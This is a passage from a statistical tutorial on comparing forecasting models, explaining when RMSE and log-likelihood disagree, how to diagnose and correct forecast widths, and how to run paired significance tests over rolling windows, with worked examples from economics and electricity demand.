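Suppose the noise in evening demand has a standard deviation of 1 GW. A model's forecasts run 0.5 GW too high on average and scatter around that level with a standard deviation of 0.5 GW. The expected squared error is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so the RMSE is 1.22 GW. Even a perfect model would have an RMSE of 1 GW, so large improvements look small. An unbiased model whose forecasts are typically 0.5 GW from the ideal mean has an RMSE of 1.12 GW, and halving that distance lowers the RMSE by only 8%.

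An analyst never observes $\mu^*$, so they can recover only part of this breakdown from the errors. The squared RMSE equals the squared mean error plus the variance of the errors. The mean error estimates the bias, but the error variance combines noise and forecast variance. If the analyst compares two models on the same outcomes, the noise is the same for both, so the expected difference between their squared errors comes only from bias and forecast variance.

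### Medians and stray samples

A forecaster minimizes expected squared error by submitting the mean of the predictive distribution. The median minimizes expected absolute error, but when outcomes are skewed it is a biased estimate of the mean and gives a higher RMSE. Suppose a household's daily electricity use has a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 kWh and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log scale. Its mean is 13.8 kWh. Submitting the mean gives an expected RMSE of 13.0 kWh, and submitting the median gives 13.6 kWh, about 4% higher. The log-likelihood is the same in both cases because the predictive distribution is the same.

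Analysts often submit medians by accident. If a model forecasts the logarithm of demand with a normal distribution, exponentiating its predicted mean gives the median of demand. Some pre-trained models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 in the tests by Besher and colleagues, produce their distributions from quantiles. The middle quantile is a median, and calculating a mean from the quantiles requires an assumption about the tails. If one model's point forecasts are means and another's are medians, some of the RMSE gap comes from that difference.

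A tiny amount of probability placed far from the rest can move the predictive mean a long way. Suppose a forecaster states the correct normal distribution for demand, with a standard deviation of 1 GW, but moves 0.1% of the probability to around 10,000 GW. The density at every real outcome falls by 0.1%, which lowers the mean log-likelihood by 0.001 nats. The predictive mean rises by about 10 GW, and the RMSE goes from 1 to about 10 GW. Deshpande and colleagues cite the general result that distributions can be close in Kullback–Leibler divergence and still have means arbitrarily far apart. A neural forecaster that generates sample paths can have this problem if one path in a thousand diverges. An analyst who sees a good log-likelihood but a very high RMSE should therefore check the largest samples first.

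### When the measures must agree

Mean log-likelihood and RMSE have to rank two models in the same order if both state normal distributions with the same constant standard deviation $\sigma$. Jewson shows this by writing out the two log-likelihoods and cancelling the terms they share. What remains is

$$\text{A's mean log-likelihood} - \text{B's} = \frac{\text{RMSE}_B^2-\text{RMSE}_A^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

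which is positive exactly when A has the lower RMSE. The result holds even if $\sigma$ is wrong, as long as it is equally wrong for both models. The size of the lead does depend on $\sigma$, though. If the RMSEs are 1.0 and 1.2 GW, A leads by 0.22 nats when both models state 1 GW and by 0.055 nats when both state 2 GW.

The measures also agree if each model states its best constant width, which for normal distributions is its own RMSE. The score at that width is $-1.419-\ln\text{RMSE}$, so the difference is

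$$\text{A's mean log-likelihood} - \text{B's} = \ln\frac{\text{RMSE}_B}{\text{RMSE}_A}.$$

This gives a conversion between the two measures. Lowering RMSE by 1% raises mean log-likelihood by 0.01 nats per forecast, and lowering RMSE from 1.2 to 1.0 GW raises it by 0.182 nats. If a gap in log-likelihood is much larger than the conversion predicts, or has the opposite sign, something other than the point forecasts produced it.

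RMSE and log-likelihood can disagree even when two models state the same widths, if those widths change from one forecast to the next. Suppose both models state a standard deviation of 1 GW for the next hour and 3 GW for the next day. Model A has an RMSE of 1.0 GW at the hour and 3.3 GW at the day, and model B has 1.3 GW and 3.0 GW. Pooled over the two horizons, B has the lower RMSE, at 2.31 GW against 2.44 GW, but A has the higher mean log-likelihood, by 0.12 nats. This happens because the log score divides each error by its stated width before squaring it, while the large errors at the long horizon dominate the pooled RMSE. Scoring each horizon separately removes this kind of disagreement, but it can recur within a horizon when some days are harder to forecast than others.

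### Wrong width

Most disagreements start with a model that has good point forecasts and states the wrong uncertainty. Suppose model A has an RMSE of 1.0 GW and states a standard deviation of 0.5 GW every day. Model B has an RMSE of 1.2 GW and states 1.2 GW. Both state normal distributions. Their mean log-likelihoods are

$$\text{A: } -0.919-\ln 0.5-\frac{1.0^2}{2\times0.5^2} = -2.226, \qquad \text{B: } -0.919-\ln 1.2-\frac{1.2^2}{2\times1.2^2} = -1.601.$$

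A has the lower RMSE, but its mean log-likelihood is also lower, by 0.625 nats. Its better point forecasts raise its mean log-likelihood by 0.182 nats, but its predictive distributions are half as wide as they should be, which lowers it by 0.807 nats.

A's stated standard deviations are too small, but this is easy to fix. The analyst takes A's errors from a period before the test, divides each by the standard deviation that A stated, and computes the root mean square of the results. Here it is 2, so A's standard deviations should have been twice as large. Doubling them in the test period raises A's mean log-likelihood to −1.419, which is 0.182 higher than B's, and leaves A's RMSE unchanged.

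The factor has to come from earlier data, because choosing it on the test outcomes would give A the best width in hindsight. It doesn't have to be precise. An estimate from 50 independent errors is typically off by about 10%, which lowers the mean log-likelihood by only 0.01 nats on average. Corrected A still scores higher than B if its stated standard deviation is between 0.69 and 1.64 GW. The main risk is that errors were generally smaller or larger in the earlier period than in the test period, which would make even a precisely estimated factor wrong.

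An operator who can rescale the forecast distributions should choose A, and otherwise B. Doubling a standard deviation takes one line of code, while improving the point forecasts by 17% might take years. It makes sense to report both scores for A and to apply the same correction to B, even if B hardly needs it.

### Width that should vary, and wrong shape

Rescaling by one factor doesn't help a model whose widths are right on average but wrong on individual days. In the earlier example with calm and volatile days, using the right standard deviation for each day gained about 0.25 nats over the best constant width. By the conversion above, that equals the gain from lowering RMSE by more than a fifth. A model that predicts which days will be hard to forecast can therefore have a higher log-likelihood than its competitor even if its point forecasts are noticeably worse.

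The shape of the forecast distribution usually matters less, but it can still change a ranking. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. If errors follow a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of 1 GW, a forecast with that exact distribution has an average log-likelihood of −1.347 nats. The best normal forecast averages −1.419, even though its mean and standard deviation are both right. A forecast with the right shape can therefore have a higher RMSE than the normal forecast and still rank above it on mean log-likelihood, provided its worse point forecasts lower its average by less than 0.072 nats.

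Deshpande and colleagues built a regression example in which this happens. They drew an explanatory variable $x$ uniformly between 0 and 25 and generated $y$ as $x$ plus Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1. One model had the correct line but assumed normal noise. The other correctly assumed Laplace noise, but its intercept was fixed at 0.45 instead of zero. They fitted the remaining parameters of both models by maximum likelihood on 100,000 points and scored the models on 395,000 new ones.

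| Model | Mean log-likelihood | RMSE | 95% interval for RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, correct line | −1.420 | 1.000 | 0.997 to 1.005 |
| Laplace noise, misplaced line | −1.389 | 1.025 | 1.022 to 1.029 |

The standard error of each log-likelihood was 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the reversal. The misplaced line reduced the Laplace model's advantage from 0.072 nats to about 0.030, but it still had the higher log-likelihood. More data wouldn't change the result, because each model has an error that fitting can't correct.

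In Deshpande and colleagues' other example, the forecast distribution is too wide. They drew 100 training points from a sine curve with added noise and fitted two Gaussian processes, which are models that treat an unknown curve as random and use a kernel function to describe how its values at different points are related. One had a periodic kernel, which suits a sine curve, but its noise variance was fixed at 1.6. The other had a more general kernel, with all its settings chosen by maximum likelihood, but it failed to fit the curve and predicted roughly zero everywhere. On 10,000 test points the periodic model had an RMSE of 0.355 and the general one 0.737, yet the general model had the higher log-likelihood. A variance of 1.6 means a standard deviation of 1.26, more than three times the periodic model's RMSE. This excess width lowered the periodic model's log-likelihood by about 0.81 nats,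 slightly more than the 0.73 it gained from better point forecasts.

Both examples use independent data rather than time series, so they show that the measures can disagree but not how often forecasters should expect it. The noise variance of 1.6 and the starting value of 0.45 were also chosen to produce the disagreement. Deshpande and colleagues are open about this and point out that all real models are wrong somewhere. They recommend deciding on a goal first, then choosing a measure to match. Their warning is mainly for people who use log-likelihood as a stand-in for another loss they will care about later.

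### Disagreement in real forecasts

The same thing happens with real forecasts. Besher and colleagues tested 13 methods on a series of monthly airline passenger numbers, forecasting the final 12 months. They reported CRPS instead of log-likelihood, and a rescaled RMSE that ranks models on a single series exactly as RMSE does. Two of the methods used the same neural network and differed only in how they attached uncertainty to its point forecasts. Both had a rescaled RMSE of 1.327, but the second had a better CRPS than the first, 22.9 compared with 27.5. The second method also had the better CRPS on the study's traffic and Covid-19 data, where the two methods' RMSEs were again identical.

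The neural model K2VAE had the best rescaled RMSE on the passenger series, 0.78, but ranked eleventh on CRPS, with 46.2. Its intervals contained all 12 outcomes but were 826,000 passengers wide on average, more than the airlines carried in any month of the series. CRPS equals absolute error for a point forecast, so K2VAE's point forecasts alone would have scored 18.0, far better than its full probabilistic forecasts. TimesFM-2.5 had the best CRPS, 15.5, and the second-best RMSE.

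These rankings come from one forecast origin and one training run, so they are weak evidence about which method is better in general. The two models that shared a network provide better evidence, because their point forecasts were identical. In this study, the two measures often disagree about which model is best, but on the Covid-19 data one model came first on both.

Exchange rates give a longer record, and economists have struggled since the 1980s to forecast them better than a random walk, which predicts no change. In *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025) made 200 one-month-ahead forecasts of changes in the pound–dollar rate from 2000 to 2017. Their benchmark was a random walk with stochastic volatility, in which the variance of the errors changes over time. One competing model, a linear regression on the latest change in the price of copper,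 had a 1.3% lower RMSE than the benchmark when fitted on all the past data. By the conversion above, that should have put its total log-likelihood 2.7 nats ahead, but it was 26.0 nats behind, or 0.13 per month.

Fan and colleagues also fitted the copper model on only the latest 100 months. Its RMSE was still 1.3% below the benchmark's, with the ratio unchanged to four decimal places, but its log-likelihood deficit shrank from 26.0 nats to 0.6. Almost all of the deficit therefore came from the distributions around the point forecasts. The copper model fitted on all past data had a slightly better CRPS than the benchmark, which suggests that it lost most of its log-likelihood in a few months when the rate moved much further than its forecasts made likely.

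The benchmark's own distributions weren't well calibrated either. Only 4.5% of outcomes fell in their top 10% region, which is 9 months instead of the expected 20. The benchmark still had a higher log-likelihood than all seven linear models at every horizon reported, even though some of those models had a lower RMSE. Fan and colleagues' proposed model, which lets the regression coefficients change over time or switch off, beat the benchmark on both measures, though few of its RMSE gains were significant in pairwise tests.

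Macroeconomic forecasts show more directly what happens when a model's uncertainty changes. *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models with Alternative Specifications* (Clark and Ravazzolo, 2012) compares models with constant error variance to versions with stochastic volatility. It forecasts American output, unemployment, inflation and interest rates from 1985 to 2011. For output and inflation, it uses only the data available at the time. The models include autoregressions (AR), which predict a variable from its own recent values, and vector autoregressions (VAR), which use the recent values of all four variables. The table shows the effect of adding stochastic volatility, and its last column converts the change in RMSE into nats.

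| Forecast | Change in RMSE | Change in mean log-likelihood | Change expected from RMSE alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 1 quarter ahead (AR) | +1.0% | +0.200 | −0.010 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter ahead (AR) | −2.3% | +0.156 | +0.023 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters ahead, to 2007 (VAR) | −6.7% | +0.104 | +0.069 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters ahead, to 2011 (VAR) | −8.6% | −0.182 | +0.090 |

For GDP growth and inflation, the log-likelihood rose far more than the point forecasts can explain. The rest of the gain must have come from the width of the forecast distributions, because Clark and Ravazzolo calculated each score from the forecast's mean and variance as if it were normal, so its shape beyond those had no effect. Calculated this way, the log-likelihood is equivalent to the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which Deshpande and colleagues suggest for users who care mainly about means and variances.

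For GDP growth, most of those gains came from stochastic volatility reducing a forecast width that had become too large, rather than from tracking volatility from quarter to quarter. The constant-variance model estimated its width from data going back to 1955, and growth became much steadier in the 1980s. This model had an RMSE of 0.518 and a mean log-likelihood of −1.044. With a constant width equal to that RMSE, the same point forecasts would have scored −0.761, which is better than the −0.844 scored by the version with stochastic volatility. The gain from stochastic volatility was still real, because no forecaster in 1985 could have known the right constant width.

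*Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Clark, 2009) found direct evidence of the excess width in similar forecasts up to 2008. For AR models with constant variance, one-quarter-ahead intervals meant to contain 70% of outcomes contained between 86.3% and 94.7%. With stochastic volatility, they contained between 65.3% and 72.6%.

The unemployment forecasts showed the opposite pattern because of the 2007–2009 recession. Until then, stochastic volatility had improved both measures. It had also narrowed the forecast distributions during the calm years, so those models assigned lower probability density to the extreme outcomes of the recession than the constant-variance models did. Clark and Ravazzolo found that, in one-quarter-ahead forecasts from 2006 to 2010, the constant-variance model scored better for a few quarters, until the stochastic-volatility model had widened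 its distributions enough to score better again. At four quarters ahead, the stochastic-volatility model had a worse log-likelihood to 2011, even though its point forecasts were better throughout and its CRPS was 9% lower over the whole period.

### Diagnosing the four combinations

Coverage and standardised errors (errors divided by the stated standard deviation) usually show why a model wins or loses on either measure. If the stated standard deviations are right on average, the root mean square of the standardised errors is close to 1. A value of 2 means the stated standard deviations are half as large as they should be, and a value of 0.5 means they are twice as large.

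For predictive distributions that aren't normal, Clark uses a version based on the PIT. Each PIT value is converted to the point on a standard normal distribution with the same cumulative probability, so a PIT of 0.975 becomes 1.96. If the forecasts are calibrated, the converted values have mean 0 and variance 1. For one of Clark's constant-variance models, the variances ranged from 0.205 for the federal funds rate (the main American policy interest rate) to 0.636 for inflation. Adding stochastic volatility raised them to between 0.848 and 1.030.

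Coverage needs more careful checking than it usually gets, because bias in the forecasts can hide intervals that are too wide. In Clark's study, a VAR's 70% intervals for the federal funds rate contained 92.6% of outcomes one quarter ahead and 70.5% two years ahead. At two years, 27.3% of outcomes fell below the interval and only 2.2% above it, because the forecasts were 1.25 percentage points too high on average. Those intervals were probably still too wide, but the bias pushed enough outcomes outside them to bring coverage close to 70%. Counting the misses on each side separately and checking the mean standardised error would reveal the bias.

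Coverage can also be right on average for a model that ignores changes in volatility. In the example with calm and volatile days, constant-width 90% intervals contain 89% of outcomes overall, but nearly 100% on calm days and 78% on volatile ones. To detect this, the analyst has to split the days by something known at the forecast origin, such as the season or the size of recent errors. Checking intervals at several levels helps detect a forecast distribution with the wrong shape. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution and the forecast is normal with the correct standard deviation, the 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes, but the 50% intervals contain 61% and the 99% intervals only 97%.

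The table gives one example of each combination. Each row compares A with the earlier model B, which has an RMSE of 1.2 GW, a stated standard deviation of 1.2 GW and a mean log-likelihood of −1.601. All errors are normally distributed. The last column shows A's score after a width correction estimated on earlier data.

| A's result | A's RMSE | A's stated SD | A's mean log-likelihood | 90% coverage | RMS standardised error | After correction |
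|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins both | 1.0 | 0.75 | −1.520 | 78% | 1.33 | −1.419 |
| Wins RMSE only | 1.0 | 0.5 | −2.226 | 59% | 2.00 | −1.419 |
| Wins log-likelihood only | 1.27 | 0.6 or 1.7, right each day | −1.429 | 90% | 1.00 | −1.429 |
| Loses both | 1.3 | 2.6 | −1.999 | 99.9% | 0.50 | −1.681 |

**A wins on both measures.** People are least likely to question this result, but A may still be poorly calibrated. In the table, A wins despite being overconfident because its point forecasts are accurate enough to outweigh its overconfidence. An operator who relied on its 90% intervals would see outcomes fall outside them on 22% of days instead of 10%. The standardised errors are therefore worth checking even when the ranking is settled.

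**If A wins on RMSE and loses on log-likelihood**, the analyst should first check the widths of A's distributions. If the root mean square of A's standardised errors is far from 1, the analyst should correct the widths on earlier data and score again. If A then wins on log-likelihood, as it does in the table, its point forecasts were better but its original widths were wrong. If A still loses and the root mean square is now close to 1, the analyst should split the standardised errors by volatility, and then compare coverage at 50% and 99%. B may be better at predicting which days will be hard to forecast, or its distributions may have a better shape. A few extreme outcomes can also produce the same result even when coverage looks reasonable, as the copper model shows.

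**A loses on RMSE and wins on log-likelihood.** A's distributions may be better, or B's may just be too narrow or too wide overall, and correcting both models' widths will usually show which. In the table, A wins because its standard deviation is small on calm days and large on volatile days, and no single correction factor can make B's do the same. In the earlier example, B also led the uncorrected A on log-likelihood alone, but that lead disappeared when A's widths were doubled. If A's win survives the correction, its distributions are worth having, and it may be possible to combine them with B's point forecasts. The combined forecasts need their own test, because the widths that suited A's errors may not suit B's.

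**A is worse on both measures.** Converted to nats, an RMSE of 1.3 instead of 1.2 GW should lower A's mean log-likelihood by 0.080. A is 0.398 nats behind B, so most of the deficit comes from its widths. Correcting them would leave only the 0.080-nat gap. To close that, A needs better point forecasts or widths that follow the difficulty of each day. If its mean error is far from zero, the simplest thing to try is subtracting the bias estimated on earlier data. For example, removing a bias of 0.6 GW would lower A's RMSE from 1.3 to 1.15 GW and put it ahead of B on both measures, once its widths were adjusted to match the smaller errors.

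## Setting up a paired test over rolling windows

If one model scores better than another on a set of windows, it may have been lucky. A paired test uses the score differences, window by window, to estimate how much the average gap would vary by chance. The analyst works in this order:

1. Choose the forecast origins, the horizon and the step size before looking at any scores.
2. Run both models from every origin with the same past data, and score them on the same outcomes.
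3. Reduce each forecast window to one number per model for each measure. For log-likelihood this is the average log density over the values in the window, and for RMSE it is the average squared error.
4. Subtract to get one score difference, $d_i$, for each window. For log-likelihood, take A's score minus B's. For squared error, take B's minus A's, so that a positive difference favours A on both measures.
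5. Test whether the mean difference is zero. With $n$ windows, mean difference $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}},$$

which the analyst compares with a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom.

6. Report the mean difference with its 95% interval, which is about two standard errors ($s_d/\sqrt n$) either side, and the number of windows.

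This version assumes that differences from separate windows are independent. Overlapping windows usually break that assumption and need a different standard error.

Amisano and Giacomini (2005), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, propose a test of this kind for log scores. The test can give more weight to some regions of the distribution. With equal weights, it extends Vuong's 1989 likelihood-ratio test to time series. Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, compare models by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. In these terms, the null hypothesis is that the two models are equally far from the true distribution, and both may be wrong.

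### Fixing the design first

An analyst who tries several estimation-window lengths and reports the one with the biggest gap between two models will often mistake luck for skill. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, call this data snooping and propose tests that cover a wide range of lengths at once.

Repeated training runs also tempt researchers to report only the best result. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500 share index. They tested 24 configurations of two kinds of recurrent neural network, the plain RNN and the LSTM, and trained each configuration 30 times. Their baseline was persistence, which forecasts that tomorrow's close will equal today's, and its RMSE was 53.16 index points. No configuration beat that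 on average, but the best of 180 runs of single-layer RNNs scored 52.99, so reporting only that run would have suggested an improvement.

The number of comparisons should also come from a rule that can't favour either model. In *Probabilistic Seasonality*, Saad and Walker (2026) compared AutoGP, which searches for a suitable Gaussian process, with X-13ARIMA-SEATS, a program statistical agencies use to remove seasonal patterns. They simulated 200 independent series at each of three lengths and forecast the next 12 months of each series. They chose 200 because it was the smallest number at which the scores of a third method, used as a reference, were stable. Adding series until AutoGP and X-13 differed significantly would have raised the chance of a false positive.

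In seasonal data, the choice of forecast origins determines which calendar months each horizon covers. Saad and Walker's series were 36, 72 or 144 months long, so every forecast started at the same point in the seasonal cycle, and three months ahead was always the same month of the year. On the 72-month series, AutoGP had significantly lower squared errors at horizons 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 and 11. These two runs of horizons are six months apart, so the pattern may come from the time of year rather than from how far ahead the forecasts were. Moving the origin forward five months at a time would spread each horizon over all twelve calendar months.

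### Identical windows, one number each

A paired test can use only the series for which both models produced a forecast, and models sometimes fail to produce one. X-13 failed on 21 of Saad and Walker's 600 simulated series, so its RMSEs came from 190 to 197 of the 200 series at each length, while AutoGP's came from all 200.

Failures rarely happen at random. In forecasts of eight American economic series, Saad and Walker dropped the December 2008 origin from the housing starts comparison because four of X-13's forecast values weren't positive and so had no logarithm. The housing market was collapsing at the time, and dropping a window in which one model broke down favours that model. It is safer to choose a fallback in advance, such as the values from a year earlier, and score it in place of the model's forecast whenever a model fails.

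Reducing each window to one number also avoids treating correlated values as independent observations. A model that is doing well at 6 p.m. is probably doing well at 7 p.m. too, so 40 windows of 24 hourly values don't provide 960 independent observations. If the score differences within a window have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, a standard error that assumes independence is 2.8 times too small. A t-statistic that should be 1 then comes out as 2.8, which looks like strong evidence.

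Many models also give slightly different forecasts each time they are trained or run, which adds noise to the differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) studies the same problem in tests that score language models on a fixed set of questions. In one paired comparison, the gap was 1.7 standard errors with a single prediction per question. Averaging the predictions for each question over five consecutive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

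A forecaster can average the scores from several training runs within each window, which compares typical runs of the two models. Averaging the forecasts instead creates an ensemble, which is a different model and often a better one. Ten of Sitaula and Opitz's LSTMs had an average RMSE of 54.06, while the ensemble of those ten had an RMSE of 53.90.

### Why pairing helps

The variance of the difference between two scores is

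$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

A window that contains a storm or a public holiday is hard for both models, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Their covariance is then large and positive, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of their shared variation.

Suppose there are 40 windows that don't overlap, and model A's mean log-likelihood is 0.10 nats higher than model B's. Each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 nats across windows, and the correlation between them is 0.95. The variance of the differences is

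$$0.81 + 0.81 - 2\times0.95\times0.81 = 0.081,$$

so their standard deviation is 0.285 and the standard error of the mean is $0.285/\sqrt{40} = 0.045$. The paired t-statistic is 0.10/0.045 = 2.22. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction if the true mean difference were zero, is 0.03. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.01 to 0.19 nats.

Ignoring the pairing would leave out the covariance, giving a variance of 1.62, a standard error of 0.201 and a t-statistic of 0.50, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.50. The same gap would no longer seem to be evidence for A. The table shows how the result depends on the correlation. Its last column gives the number of windows needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.10 nats.

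| Correlation between the models' scores | Standard error with 40 windows | t-statistic | Windows needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.201 | 0.50 | 1,272 |
| 0.5 | 0.142 | 0.70 | 636 |
| 0.8 | 0.090 | 1.11 | 255 |
| 0.9 | 0.064 | 1.57 | 128 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 2.22 | 64 |

With a correlation of 0.95, pairing is worth as much as having 20 times as many windows.

People often lose this gain by computing a separate confidence interval for each model and checking whether the two overlap. If A averages −1.40 nats and B averages −1.50, their 95% intervals run from −1.69 to −1.11 and from −1.79 to −1.21. The intervals mostly overlap, so a reader would probably conclude that the models are about equally good. Intervals this wide would be separate only if the gap were larger than 0.58 nats, whereas a gap of 0.09 is enough for the paired test and 0.40 for the unpaired test.

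Separate intervals for each model don't show how strongly the models' scores are correlated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives a counterexample showing that one error bar per model is not always enough to compare models, and reports that paired analysis can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired analysis can. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), also about language models, recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation between their scores. Forecasters could do the same with almost no extra work.

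However, a high correlation doesn't guarantee a small standard error. Suppose models A and B forecast normal distributions with the same means, but A's standard deviation is correct and B's is half as large. Their log densities are perfectly correlated because both depend only on the squared error, but B's falls four times as fast as A's as the squared error grows. For single forecasts, A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.71 nats and B's have 2.83, so the difference has a standard deviation of 2.12. Comparisons with an overconfident model are therefore noisier than the correlation suggests.

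### Testing RMSE through squared errors

Each window's log-likelihood is an average, and the mean of these averages is the overall mean log-likelihood if the windows have equal length. RMSE doesn't work this way, because the root comes after the averaging. In this example, with errors in gigawatts, the two ways of summarising the same windows rank the models differently:

| Model | RMSE in window 1 | RMSE in window 2 | Mean of the two | Overall RMSE |
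|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.24 |
| B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

A has the lower average per-window RMSE, but B has the lower overall RMSE. The square of the overall RMSE equals the square of the average per-window RMSE plus the variance of the per-window RMSEs. Averaging the per-window RMSEs leaves out that variance, so it understates the overall error of a model whose accuracy varies a lot between windows.

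A t-test on the differences in squared error tests whether two models have the same overall RMSE, because their overall RMSEs are equal exactly when their mean squared errors are equal. A t-test on per-window RMSEs is also valid, but it tests whether the models have the same average RMSE per window.

Saad and Walker plot RMSE but run their paired t-tests on squared errors at each of twelve horizons, with a correction for multiple tests. AutoGP had significantly lower squared errors than X-13 at all twelve horizons on the 144-month series, and at all but the first on the 36-month series. The simulated series are independent of each other, as the tests assume, whereas rolling windows over one history seldom are. All the series came from one artificial process, a straight trend plus a yearly wave of growing size, so the results are much stronger evidence about that process than about real economic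 data.

They ran the same kind of test on the interval score, which adds a penalty to an interval's width when the outcome falls outside it. AutoGP's advantage was less consistent on this score. It was significant at eight of twelve horizons on the longest series and seven of twelve on the shortest, and results on the 72-month series were mixed.

### An interval for the RMSE gap

A mean difference in squared gigawatts is hard to interpret, so the analyst should convert it back. Because $a^2-b^2=(a-b)(a+b)$,

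$$\mathrm{RMSE}_B - \mathrm{RMSE}_A = \frac{\bar d}{\mathrm{RMSE}_A+\mathrm{RMSE}_B}.$$

When the two RMSEs are close, dividing both ends of the interval for $\bar d$ by the sum of the RMSEs gives a good approximate interval for the difference between them.

Sitaula and Opitz averaged the forecasts of ten LSTMs and compared this ensemble with persistence over 966 test days. They used the Diebold–Mariano test with a small-sample correction, which in its usual form for one-step forecasts is the same as a paired t-test. The ensemble's RMSE was 53.90 and persistence's was 53.16. The mean difference in squared error was 79.5 in favour of persistence, with a test statistic of 1.35 and a p-value of 0.178. The standard error was therefore 79.5/1.35, or about 59, which gives a 95% interval from −36 to 195 squared points. Dividing the difference and its interval by the sum of the two RMSEs (53.90 +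 53.16) puts the ensemble's RMSE 0.74 index points above persistence's, with an interval from 0.34 points below to 1.82 above.

If the RMSEs are further apart, the delta method is more accurate. A small change in a mean squared error changes its root by that amount divided by twice the root. The analyst therefore computes, for each window,

$$g_i = \frac{\text{B's squared error}_i}{2\,\mathrm{RMSE}_B} - \frac{\text{A's squared error}_i}{2\,\mathrm{RMSE}_A},$$

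and the standard error of the RMSE gap is the standard deviation of the $g_i$ divided by $\sqrt n$. The choice can matter. If B's errors are exactly 1.2 times A's in every window, the shortcut gives a standard error twice as large as the delta method's.

A bootstrap gives an interval for the gap between A's and B's overall RMSEs without a formula. The analyst draws $n$ windows at random with replacement, keeping A's and B's errors from the same window together, and recomputes both RMSEs and the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps gives the interval. If the windows are dependent, the analyst has to draw blocks of neighbouring windows instead.

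### Choosing between the t, Wilcoxon and sign tests

The paired t-test has two common alternatives. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. The sign test only counts how many windows each model won. Both test different hypotheses from the t-test, although people often describe them as versions of it that don't need a normal distribution.

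| Test | Information used | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Actual size of each difference | The mean difference is zero |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Sign of each difference and its rank by size | The differences are symmetric around zero |
| Sign test | Sign only | The median difference is zero, so each model is equally likely to win a window |

When the differences are symmetric, their mean and median are equal, and all three tests address the same question. The Wilcoxon test can then be the better choice because it often has more power when large differences are common. But score differences are often skewed, and the tests can then favour different models. Suppose A beats B in 18 of 20 windows by an average of 0.1 nats and loses the other two by 1.5 nats each. The sign test and the Wilcoxon test both favour A, with p-values of 0.0004 and about 0.01. But the mean difference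 is −0.06 nats (t-statistic −0.54), so B has the higher mean log-likelihood.

Overconfident forecasters tend to produce this pattern. The earlier forecaster who stated three-quarters of the correct standard deviation scores 0.10 nats lower on average than one who states the correct distribution, but has the higher log density on 61% of days, because most outcomes fall near the mean, where the narrower density is higher. With enough days, the sign test would favour the overconfident forecaster. The Wilcoxon test would too, by a smaller margin, because the average difference over two randomly chosen days favours that forecaster 52% of the time. The log score is strictly proper, but this only guarantees that the correct distribution has the highest expected score, and neither test compares expected scores.

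Window length also affects the result of the sign test. If each window averages 12 independent days, the same overconfident forecaster wins only 29% of windows, so the test favours its competitor. The expected difference is 0.10 nats per day in both cases.

*Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (Manokhin, 2026) uses Wilcoxon tests to compare its proposed method, CSP, with DeepNPTS, a neural network. CSP needs no training and builds its forecasts from past values at the same point in the season and from the past errors of a simple seasonal forecast. The comparison used ten series from each of six datasets, with five to seven non-overlapping windows per series, for a total of 380 paired windows. CSP had the better CRPS, with a p-value of about $4\times10^{-10}$. The test assumes that the 380 windows are independent, but they come from only 60 series,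 so the p-value probably exaggerates the evidence.

For quantile loss, the Wilcoxon test again favoured CSP, with a p-value of about $7\times10^{-10}$, but DeepNPTS had the lower mean loss, 0.388 against 0.405. The test and the means may disagree partly because Manokhin divided each score by the median across six methods in that window before testing, which gives hard windows less weight. The test also ranks the differences, which further reduces the influence of large ones. Someone whose costs depend on the average loss would choose DeepNPTS.

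The results for a third method, SeasonalNPTS, show how a rank test can hide the risk in a model. SeasonalNPTS had the best CRPS of the six methods in 118 windows, against 39 for CSP, but came fifth or sixth in 114, against 52 for CSP. The Wilcoxon test found no significant difference between the two on CRPS (p = 0.17). On average, CSP's CRPS was 0.915 times the median method's, and SeasonalNPTS's was 0.963 times. A user who needs to avoid terrible forecasts would have good reason to prefer CSP.

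Mean log-likelihood and mean squared error are both averages, so the t-test is the one that matches them. The other two tests are a useful check. If their results differ from the t-test's, a few extreme windows are probably dominating the mean, and the analyst should look at those windows before trusting any of the p-values. Simonis and colleagues recommend plotting the individual scores as well as averaging them, for instance against the horizon or outside conditions that might favour one model.

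### How many windows are enough

Before running anything, the analyst can estimate how many windows the test needs. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true mean difference $\delta$, the approximate number is

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2} \approx 7.85\,\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the score differences. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which is called the power of the test. A pilot run on earlier data can supply $\sigma_d$, and $\delta$ should be the smallest gap that would change the user's decision. Halving $\delta$ quadruples the number of windows.

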